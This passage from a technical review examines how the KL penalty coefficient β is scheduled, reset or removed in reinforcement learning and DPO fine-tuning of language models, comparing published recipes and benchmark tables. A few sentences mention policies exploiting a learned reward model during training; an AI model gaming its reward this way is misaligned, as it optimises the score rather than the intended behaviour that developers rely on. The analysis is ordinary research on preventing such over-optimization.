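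*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this problem and attributes unstable training to it. DeepSeek's correction multiplies k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, which makes the gradient unbiased. A reset also helps for a while, because it returns every ratio between policy and reference to 1. Some of the benefit NVIDIA saw from resets may therefore have come from reducing noise in the estimator, and NVIDIA might have needed fewer resets with a better one.

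The size of each term in the loss also doesn't reliably show how much it contributes to the updates. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero on fresh samples, even when its gradient is large. The KL term can therefore make up most of the loss even when most of the gradient comes from the reward part.

NVIDIA's next version, ProRL v2, switched to the k2 estimator of KL in the loss and capped each token's log-ratio at 10. According to *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, it still reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL jumped or validation scores stalled. It did not clear the optimizer's state, so restarting the optimizer is evidently not essential. The model at 3,000 steps was more accurate overall than the earlier version at 2,000, but NVIDIA does not report a run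 without resets for comparison.

Resets did not prevent an eventual plateau. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the 3,000-step model in two ways. One kept the original recipe, which samples 16 responses per prompt and includes periodic resets. The other sampled 512 responses per prompt, with fewer prompts per step and a higher learning rate.

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
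|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 responses per prompt, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 responses per prompt, 134 steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

The original recipe gained less than one point in each area, and its mathematics and puzzle scores peaked at step 225 and then fell. Sampling more responses gained between 1.2 and 1.5 points in slightly less time. By this stage, a better chance of finding good responses seems to have mattered more than a looser anchor.

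### An anchor that trails the policy

A reset moves the anchor all at once. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) instead move it gradually toward the policy. At each anchor update, the anchor's new weights are η times its old weights plus 1 − η times the policy's weights. They compared this anchor with a fixed one, so their paper is the most direct test of a moving anchor on reasoning tasks.

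Their equations also show why a trailing anchor leaves more room to learn. Suppose that the reward keeps pulling the weights in one direction. Let α be the learning rate and λ measure how strongly the policy's output responds to a change in that direction. After an initial period, the policy moves at a fraction

(1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. With a fixed anchor, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops where the penalty balances the reward. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, it keeps moving at half speed. The trailing anchor slows the policy without limiting how far it can go. The penalty can't be arbitrarily strong, however, because the gap between the policy and its anchor becomes unstable if αβλ exceeds 1 + η in any direction.

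For mathematics, Zhang and Ba trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had used. The model scored higher on all six benchmarks with a trailing anchor than with a fixed one, averaging 52.8% instead of 50.3%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Its average over seven datasets was 34.8% with a trailing anchor and 31.2% with a fixed one.

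A less noisy estimate of the KL helped even more. It computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most probable tokens at each position and samples only the rest. Combined with the trailing anchor, it raised the search average from 34.8% to 42.3%. This estimator worked best with η = 0.99 and an anchor update every 10 steps, which means the old weights' share of the anchor halves about every 690 steps.

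A trailing anchor also loosens the tie to the initial model, so a fixed anchor with a smaller β might have closed part of the gap. Zhang and Ba could not drop the penalty altogether, however, because training collapsed without a small positive β when they updated all of the model's weights.

They recommend penalizing each token in the loss instead of subtracting the KL divergence from the reward. On long responses, subtracting it from the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token. Shah and colleagues, however, got better results with the penalty in the reward than with k3 in the loss, so the right choice may depend on the task and the estimator.

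### Raising β during training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OThink-MR1*, make the opposite case to annealing. They argue that a large β early in training prevents the policy from exploring, while a small β late in training allows drastic changes that make it unstable. They borrow the idea from ε-greedy learning, in which an agent takes many random actions at first and fewer as it learns. Their schedule over t training steps is

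β(s) = β_mid − (β_mid − β_min) s/w, for s ≤ w

β(s) = β_min + (β_max − β_min)(s − w)/(t − w), for w < s ≤ t

where β_mid is halfway between β_min and β_max, and w is 30% of t. They describe β as starting small and gradually growing, but the formula first lowers it from the midpoint to the minimum and only then raises it.

| Task | β at the start | β at 30% | β at the end | Average β | Constant β in the comparison |
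|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0085 | 0.01 |
| Counting objects in images | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0655 | 0.04 |

They trained Qwen2-VL models, which take both images and text, using GRPO with rewards for a correct answer and a correct format. The table below compares their test accuracy with that of supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks.

| Model and task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Constant β | Changing β |
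|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, geometry | 15.5% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 34.4% |
| 7B, geometry | 33.2% | 43.5% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| 2B, counting | 42.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| 7B, counting | 76.0% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 78.0% |

The geometry comparison is fairer because Liu and colleagues tried six constant values from 0 to 0.05 on the 2B model and used the best, 0.01, which is close to the schedule's average. The schedule scored 4.1 points higher with the small model and 3.5 points higher with the large one. With 753 test problems, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Liu and colleagues also report only one score per setting, so the evidence for a benefit is suggestive at best.

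On the counting task, β never went below the comparison run's constant value of 0.04, so the 12-point gain for the small model could simply mean that 0.04 was too weak. This also contradicts the stated rationale, since the run with the changing β was never freer to explore than the constant one. The runs were also short, using only 100 examples for the small model and 120 for the large one, because accuracy on counting began to fall with more training.

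The conflict with annealing depends partly on what "exploration" means. A low β lets the policy move further from the initial model, but its samples can become less varied as it moves toward high-reward responses. In NVIDIA's test, the penalty preserved variety. A strong early penalty should also protect against the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues describe, whereas a schedule that starts with β near zero would not.

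Raising β has some theoretical support, since the idealized learner described earlier reaches a chosen distance from the reference fastest if the penalty comes only at the end. Delaying the penalty saves time if the early movement is in a good direction, which is more likely when a program checks the answers. But an exact learner would end the geometry run at the optimum for β = 0.02, which did worse than 0.01 when held constant, so if the gain from raising β is real, it must come from the path of training.

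### Training without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, gives the usual argument that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move very far from its initial state, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to limit what the model learns, but it doesn't show that removing it is safe. The type of reward provides some reassurance, because DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

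A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The paper adds its changes one at a time to show how much each contributes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. DAPO still limits each update by clipping the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28.

Other reports treat removing the KL penalty as a settled choice. *MiMo* (2025), on a model from Xiaomi, says the removal releases the policy's full potential without loss of stability. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls it common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *GLM-4.5* (2025) leaves the KL term out of GRPO for its reasoning stage. These accounts of large runs are useful, but none gives benchmark scores with and without the penalty.

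Two controlled tests also favor removing the penalty. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found that the penalty was not essential and significantly limited growth in response length. The Skywork-OR1 project tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the penalty, the KL divergence fell quickly toward zero and scores on AIME 2024 leveled off, so the project trained without it.

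The Skywork result is evidence against NVIDIA's defense of the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that dropping the penalty suits base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already reasons well benefits from keeping it. Skywork's model belonged to the same distilled family as NVIDIA's but did better without the penalty. A difference in β could explain the conflict, because NVIDIA's value of 0.0001 is far too small to keep a policy close to its reference, and NVIDIA also reset the reference. The survey mentions two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

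In the small-scale experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end of a response, and errors increased during training. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch. It limited each update, as PPO's clipping does, so the failure isn't evidence for an anchor to the initial model.

### What developers do when rewards are mixed

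DeepSeek adopted resets early. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The model scored 47% on AIME 2024. DAPO, which has no penalty, scored three points higher from the same base model in half as many steps, but the two recipes differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show which anchor is better. Kimi K2 also keeps a penalty, which, as described earlier, measures distance from the policy at the start of each round.

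| Recipe | β | Reference policy | Evidence for the choice of anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B run | 0.001 | latest policy every 400 steps | recipe only |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | recent policy, after a plateau, a drop in scores or a KL jump | test of β on entropy, before-and-after evidence for resets |
| NVIDIA, ProRL v2 | positive | current policy every 200–500 steps, or sooner | recipe only |
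| *DAPO* | 0 | none | argument, no separate test |
| *MiMo* | 0 | none | reported experience |
| *GLM-4.5*, reasoning stage | 0 | none | recipe only |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 | none | reported experience |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies by domain | a reference policy, no reset schedule given | reported experience |

None of these recipes lowers β on a schedule. Developers who want a looser anchor have either reset the reference or removed the penalty.

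*DeepSeek-V3.2* is the most informative about mixed rewards. It combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one reinforcement learning stage of thousands of steps. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, while a generative reward model grades general responses against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The paper gives no coefficients or scores for this comparison.

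Varying β by domain fits the mathematics results of Ackermann and colleagues, where dropping the penalty was harmful only when a language model was the judge. A single β for a mixed run would have to be low enough for rewards from a program and high enough for rewards from a model. A schedule that lowers β for every domain at once has the same problem, because it would loosen the anchor on the general prompts just as the policy got better at exploiting their reward model.

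GLM-4.5 separates the two kinds of training instead. Its general stage combines rules, AI feedback and a reward model trained on human preferences. The developers saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps of training on instruction following, which they credit to the combination of feedback sources. The report describes removing the KL term only for the reasoning stage, so this result doesn't show that a penalty is unnecessary with learned rewards.

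## Decaying β in DPO

DPO has no KL term, so lowering β does something different from lowering the KL penalty in RLHF. It lets the policy move further before the loss levels off, but it also makes each gradient smaller. In the most direct test of annealing β in DPO, three preset schedules scored about the same as a fixed β, while a controller that lowered β in response to feedback scored somewhat higher.

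### One coefficient, two effects

For one preference pair, let m be the margin, the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, in nats. (Earlier sections used m for 1/β.) The scaled margin is z = βm and the loss is −log σ(z). The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

−β σ(−z)

The factor σ(−z) is one half at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. It falls toward zero as the margin grows, and so determines where learning levels off. The factor β in front multiplies every update.

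Suppose that annotators choose the preferred response 75% of the time. The average loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 0.75, or m = log 3/β. This minimum is at 11 nats for β = 0.1 and 110 nats for β = 0.01, so reducing β tenfold moves it ten times further from the reference. The initial slope of the loss toward the minimum also becomes ten times smaller. The table shows the size of the slope for a pair whose label never varies.

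| Margin (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 |

A pair with a margin of about 31 nats pushes the policy equally hard at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Below that margin, the push is stronger at β = 0.1, and above it, at β = 0.01. The effect of lowering β therefore depends on when the schedule does it. Dropping β from 0.1 to 0.01 when a pair has a margin of 20 nats cuts the push by more than half. Making the same change at 50 nats makes the push almost six times stronger, because the pair had nearly stopped contributing at β = 0.1.

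### Distance from the reference rises with β, then falls

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the combined effect by training Qwen3-4B with many constant values of β on preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset. Every run used the same learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale gradients.

| β | KL from the reference (nats per token) | Average margin (nats) |
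|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

A simple stopping rule gives this shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends once the push β σ(−βm) drops below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise and the limited length of the run. The margin at that point is

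m = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is at most 2τ, the push is below the tolerance from the first step and the policy hardly moves. The final margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values. The observed peak implies that τ is about 0.0006, so the policy should not learn when β is below 0.0012.

The rule is only roughly right. With that τ, it predicts a margin of 461 nats at β = 0.0025 and 275 at β = 0.01, three to four times the measured averages. Kruzhilov adds a free scale factor to match the measured size. The policy also moved a fair distance at β = 0.001, where the rule predicts no movement. Since τ comes from the same sweep, the match in shape shows consistency but doesn't independently confirm the rule.

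The peak is well below the β values that developers usually choose for DPO. At 0.01 and above, a smaller β still moved the policy further from the reference, as the standard account predicts. But a schedule that decays β toward zero will eventually pass the peak. Setting β to zero in DPO removes the training signal, whereas in RLHF it removes the anchor and leaves the reward.

Most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor of β cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training, β must be as low as 0.00001 in one set-up and 0.0000007 in another before Adam's updates shrink to half their normal size. At ordinary values, a constant β therefore changes where learning levels off but has little direct effect on its speed.

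That calculation assumes a constant β. If β falls during the run, Adam's average still includes larger earlier gradients, so updates shrink until the average adjusts. With Adam's default settings, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many DPO runs. A decaying β can therefore act partly as extra learning-rate decay, even with Adam.

### A loss that separates the two effects

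Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant, which gives

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βm))/2)

The slope is now −σ(−βm), so it starts at −1/2 for every pair, whatever the value of β. For any positive β, the same policy minimizes the loss as before. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −m/2, whose slope stays constant however large m gets. In Kruzhilov's runs, this limiting case was less stable than any positive β.

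With plain gradient descent, the new loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a different learning rate. An ordinary DPO run at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 should match the new loss at a learning rate of 0.00001. In experiments, the two scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, ordinary DPO won 48.6% of comparisons and the new loss won 49.4%. At β = 0.02, the figures were 62.4% and 63.4%.

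So the reformulation won't necessarily produce a better model. Its advantage for annealing is that lowering β would change only the point where learning levels off. With plain gradient descent, a developer could get the same result from ordinary DPO by raising the learning rate in proportion to 1/β. Kruzhilov tested only constant values of β, so we don't yet know whether a decaying β works better in this form.

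The same work gives a reason not to monitor annealed DPO by its loss. Two ordinary runs, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, ended with validation losses of 0.5210 and 0.5219. Their KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token, and the run that moved further had a win rate 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. The loss depends only on the product βm, so a large margin at a small β can give the same loss as a small margin at a large β. The loss also changes with β even when the model stays the same. For a pair with a margin of 20 nats, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31.

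### Which way does a small β pull?

Published descriptions of β in DPO contradict each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a small β conservative and says it keeps the policy close to the reference. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise associates smaller values with softer updates and tighter anchoring. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reading, in which low values permit aggressive updates and high values are conservative.

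Each description fits one of the two effects. The first step of plain gradient descent is proportional to β, so a small β gives softer updates early on. A value far below the peak, such as 0.0005 in the HelpSteer3 runs, also keeps the policy close to the reference for the whole run. For full runs at ordinary values, the usual reading is correct. A larger β needs fewer nats to reach the same scaled margin, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is wrong to argue that a large β requires a large margin.

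*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested constant values of β on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2. Lowering β generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2 until the constraint became too weak. The best constant is often small, which is a reason to try annealing, but a schedule then has to beat a well-chosen small constant, not just the common default of 0.1.

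### Preset schedules and feedback control

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared preset schedules for β with a fixed β. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open base model, on ordinary conversations, then trained it with DPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4. They used a version of the Adam optimizer. Every run started with β at 0.01, and the fixed run kept it there. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled figures as the main measure.

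| How β changed | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Linear schedule | 19.7% | 18.4% |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Feedback control | 22.7% | 21.1% |

Qu and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.0 to 1.2 points for such scores. If we treat two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.6 points. The exponential schedule, the best of the schedules, beat the fixed β by 1.1 points, and the cosine schedule did slightly worse than the fixed β, so none of the three is clearly better than the others. Feedback control beat the fixed β by 3.5 points, a little over two standard errors. It beat the exponential schedule by 2.4 points, which is less convincing. These standard errors presumably reflect the choice of test prompts, and repeated training runs would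 add more variation.

#### How the controller works

The controllers described earlier for RLHF aim for a KL divergence. This one aims for a scaled margin. At each step, it averages the margins in the batch, multiplies by the current β to get z, and updates

β ← β exp(−0.1 (z − z*))

where z* is the target, 0.4 in the main Llama3-8B run. If z is above the target, β falls, and if z is below it, β rises. With a steady margin, β would settle at 0.4/m, which is 0.01 for a margin of 40 nats and 0.005 for 80. Near that point, the error in log β halves about every 17 updates.

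The controller is designed to keep σ(−z), which Qu and colleagues call the learning signal, near 0.40 instead of letting it decay. At a constant β, this decay stops DPO from separating a pair ever further. The controller removes that limit by lowering β as margins grow, which raises the target margin and lets them grow more. Drift from the reference policy then depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

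This did not visibly damage the model's other abilities in one pass through the data. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the controlled Llama3-8B averaged 65.5, compared with 65.7 for fixed-β DPO and 62.2 before preference training.

#### Did β fall, and how far?

The reported signals imply that β did decay. With β fixed at 0.01, the learning signal ended at 0.343, which corresponds to a scaled margin of 0.65, or about 65 nats before scaling. The controller's target was a scaled margin of 0.4. If the margin also reached 65 nats under the controller, β must have been about 0.006 by then, or lower if the margin was larger.

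The gradients support this estimate. After the controller switched on at step 84, the gradient norm averaged 73 in the controlled run and 90 in the fixed one, even though the controlled run had the larger learning signal. If the margin was equally sensitive to the weights in both runs, β must have averaged roughly a quarter below 0.01. However, β may not have fallen throughout. The controller switches on when the signal drops to a threshold, and Qu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.40 to 0.45. At 0.45, the scaled margin is only 0.2, so the controller would first have raised β.

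This matters for the schedules because Qu and colleagues gave them the same initial and final β as the controlled run but never state the final value. If it was about 0.006, all three schedules were very mild, since β would still have been between 0.0077 and 0.008 halfway through the run. The near-identical scores would then be weak evidence about stronger annealing. If the final value was much lower, the result is better evidence against preset schedules. The comparison also gives no KL divergences, so we can't tell whether the controlled run used its distance from the reference more efficiently or moved further from it.

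Another untested possibility is that a smaller constant β, such as 0.006, would have closed some of the gap to the controller. Fixed-β DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest value in the sweep, and got steadily worse as β increased to 0.8.

A gain on AlpacaEval 2 may also not hold up under a different judge. Qu and colleagues tested an earlier study's released Llama3-8B models on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model without preference training scored 26.4%, and every preference-trained model scored lower, with DPO at 16.3%.

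#### A target that is too low

The controller replaces the choice of β with the choice of z*, and on Llama3-8B that choice could go badly wrong.

| Target scaled margin z* | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.35 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.45 | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.50 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.70 | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| DPO, fixed β | 19.2% | 17.2% |

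At a target of 0.2, the Llama model fell below the 6.8% it had scored before preference training. For the same margin, holding the scaled margin at 0.2 requires half the β that a target of 0.4 does. A lower β lets the margin grow, which then requires an even lower β. Loosening the constraint too far seems to have caused the collapse, as in the over-optimization curves for DPO described earlier, though the scores alone can't confirm this. The Qwen model did not collapse at the same target.

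Qu and colleagues narrowed the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 on a separate dataset before running AlpacaEval 2. The main results use the best target in that range for each model, which makes the controller look slightly better than it is. The three Llama scores in the range average 21.6%, 2.4 points above fixed-β DPO.

#### Starting from a strong anchor

A controller that corrects β should not depend much on where β starts. In practice, it did.

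| Initial β | Fixed β | Feedback control | Feedback control, adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% | 21.5% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 0.80 | 6.6% | 15.2% | 19.7% |

The controlled runs eventually reached similar learning signals, but the one that began at 0.8 finished 7.5 points behind the one that began at 0.01. With a large β, the loss levels off at small margins, so the model learns little from the pairs in the early batches. Lowering β also takes time. At a scaled margin of 1, β falls by 6% per update, and going from 0.8 to 0.01 would take about 73 of the run's roughly 470 updates. The learning rate is also declining during those updates, on its own schedule.

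This is a problem for the continuation argument. Starting with a strong penalty does not hurt an exact learner, but in a single pass of DPO it used up training time that the model did not recover.

The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. Qu and colleagues add up the learning signal a run lost early on, relative to the run that started with β at 0.01, and lower z* for the remaining steps to make up the difference. With an initial β of 0.8, z* drops from 0.40 to 0.324. The remedy recovered more than half of the loss, but it requires a reference run from a good initial β, so a developer can use it only after finding one.

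### Changing β between examples

Several other methods vary β in DPO but aren't evidence about annealing. Some give different pairs different values of β, with no overall trend during training.

| Method | Do pairs get different values of β? | Does β change over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | no | yes, on a path chosen in advance |
| LSC-DPO (feedback control) | no | yes, falling as margins grow |
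| β-DPO | only between batches | it varies around its initial value |
| ε-DPO | yes | yes, through the batch average |
| SP²DPO | yes | no |

#### By batch

β-DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts from an experiment on data quality. They trained Pythia models on human-labeled dialogues in which both responses were reasonable, and on a version where a small model had written the rejected response, which made the two easy to tell apart. On the closely matched pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the easy pairs, a larger β tended to help.

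They therefore adjust β for each batch:

β_batch = β_0 (1 + α(M − M_0))

M is β_0 times the batch's average margin, M_0 is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α is between 0 and 1. With β_0 = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose M is 0.4 above M_0 gets β = 0.12, and one whose M is 0.4 below gets β = 0.08. β doesn't decay as margins grow, because M_0 follows M. If M rises steadily, M_0 lags behind it and β stays slightly above β_0.

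Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% over DPO on Pythia models of three sizes. But their method also filters the data, favoring pairs with typical margins over outliers, so the changing β doesn't account for the whole gain. They rejected using a separate β for every pair because it made training unstable.

#### By example

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β separately for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, checks whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training several models to compare would take too much compute, so ε-DPO approximates the answer from the outputs of the current policy and the reference. It imitates a lower β by moving the policy's token scores slightly further from the reference's, and a higher β by moving them slightly closer.

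A pair's β drops to β/(1 + ε) if the preferred response's advantage over the rejected one grows steadily as β decreases, and rises to β/(1 − ε) if that advantage grows steadily as β increases. Otherwise β stays the same. After each update, the batch's average β becomes the new baseline, so small changes accumulate. With ε = 0.01, if 60% of pairs get a lower β and 40% get a higher one, the baseline shrinks by about 0.2% per step and loses more than half its value in 400 steps.

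ε-DPO won 46.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and 35.6% with a Mistral model, compared with 26.8%. On human-labeled dialogues, it also used less KL for a given win rate than a method that updates DPO's reference, which the next section covers.

Lee and colleagues noticed that their rule tends to raise β for pairs with small margins, while β-DPO does the opposite and raises it for batches with large margins. Both choices are defensible because they rely on different effects of β. Wu and colleagues want easy pairs to level off sooner so that the model does not overfit to them, while Lee and colleagues want confusing pairs to have larger gradients.

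#### In advance

He et al. choose β for each pair before training starts. Three language models rate the size of the difference between the two responses and their confidence that the label is right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. β increases linearly with the product of the two ratings, from 0.03 to 0.3. A pair that differs by a serious factual error, with ratings of 0.8 and 0.9, gets β = 0.22, while a pair with a doubtful difference in style, with ratings of 0.2 and 0.5, gets 0.057.

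The larger β is meant to enforce clear preferences more strongly, and at the start of training it does. A pair with β = 0.3 then counts ten times as much in the gradient as a pair with β = 0.03. Adam doesn't cancel this difference, because it rescales the whole batch's gradient, not each pair's. But the advantage reverses at a margin of about 10 nats. At 20 nats, the pair with the smaller β counts 14 times as much, so the model learns from the clearest pairs first but also stops learning from them first.

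The method improved the length-controlled win rate over DPO at a well-tuned single β on two of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It removes the need for a separate search over β for each model, but it requires annotating about 60,000 pairs.

#### The later comparison

Qu and colleagues also ran β-DPO and ε-DPO in their own setup, where both scored lower than in their original papers. The first column below comes from Lee and colleagues, who took the DPO and β-DPO scores from earlier publications. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

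| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, published scores | Llama3-8B, later comparison | Qwen3-8B, later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed β | 40.3% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 19.6% | 19.4% |
| LSC-DPO | – | 22.7% | 22.1% |

Scores in the first column are much higher because those runs started from a model already trained extensively to follow instructions. Within each set-up, the newest method scores best, and its inventors ran the comparison. This is common in this literature, and usually means they tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

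The initial value of β explains some of the difference. When Qu and colleagues started Llama3-8B at β = 0.05, ε-DPO scored 15.6% and fixed-β DPO scored 10.4%. At 0.01, where DPO did best, the lead shrank to 0.4 points. ε-DPO seems to have helped mainly when β started too high. Its baseline β can fall during a run, so part of the gain may have come from ordinary annealing. Letting β vary between pairs while holding its average constant would show how much.

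## Updated reference models and drift from the base model

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of a looser anchor on reward, and only a few measured what the model had lost. Measuring those losses matters more when the reference is updated, because repeated resets let the policy move further from the base model even at a constant β. Drift can mean a large KL divergence from the base model or a loss of its abilities, and the two don't always occur together.

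### Updating the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update DPO's reference during training and call the result trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). The soft version mixes the policy's weights θ into the reference after every step:

θ_ref ← α θ + (1 − α) θ_ref

The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The paper applies the same updates to IPO and to KTO, a loss computed on single responses labeled good or bad.

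A hard update returns every pair's margin to zero. At β = 0.05, a pair with a margin of 60 nats has a gradient weight of only 0.0024. The update raises this to 0.025, so the model starts learning again from pairs it had already separated. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO gets stuck because its loss flattens while the probabilities of both responses are falling, and that an update lets training reverse the fall. On the toy problem that Rafailov and colleagues used, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and TR-DPO moved it back to the preferred sequence.

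Resetting the reference to the current policy and training again on the same preference pairs moves the policy further from the initial model without any new evidence. If annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 3 relative to the reference, after scaling the log-odds by β. A second round that reaches the optimum multiplies them by 3 again. After three such rounds, the policy is as far from the initial model as a single round would have moved it if annotators had agreed 96% of the time.

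#### Update rates and intervals

The table shows part of a sweep with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on 500 prompts per task. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reference update | Dialogue: wins and losses | Summaries: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 40.0% and 37.8% | 41.2% and 48.6% |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4% and 32.4% | 46.6% and 41.2% |
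| Soft, α = 0.8 | 39.2% and 41.6% | 19.0% and 75.4% |
| Hard, every 64 steps | 29.6% and 51.0% | 30.4% and 59.6% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 41.8% and 34.2% | 47.4% and 42.0% |
| Hard, every 1,024 steps | 42.8% and 34.6% | – |

Updating the reference model too often made results noticeably worse, and the best settings led by modest margins. On summaries, the lead at τ = 512 has a one-sided p-value of 0.049, which is weak evidence after a search over a dozen settings. On dialogue, the same setting led by 7.6 points in this sweep but by only 3.0 in the main comparison.

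On summaries with τ = 512, the updated reference had some bigger leads with the larger models: 8.4 points with DPO, 14.3 with IPO and 15.0 with KTO at 6.9 billion parameters, and 16.6 with KTO at 12 billion. But one pass through 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes only about 573 steps. These runs therefore updated the reference once, about 60 steps before the end, when a linearly decaying learning rate would have been at 13% of its peak. Such a large effect from so late a change is surprising, and differences between training runs may explain some of the gap. With the 12-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO lost to DPO on summaries by 3.6 points. In the summarization experiment described earlier, resets added nothing to DPO on three of the four models.

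The experiments with Llama3-8B are a better test, because updating the reference model every 32 steps gives about 14 updates in a run. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Base model had only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, while the Instruct model was Meta's finished assistant.

| Model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft, α = 0.8 | Hard, every 32 steps |
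|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

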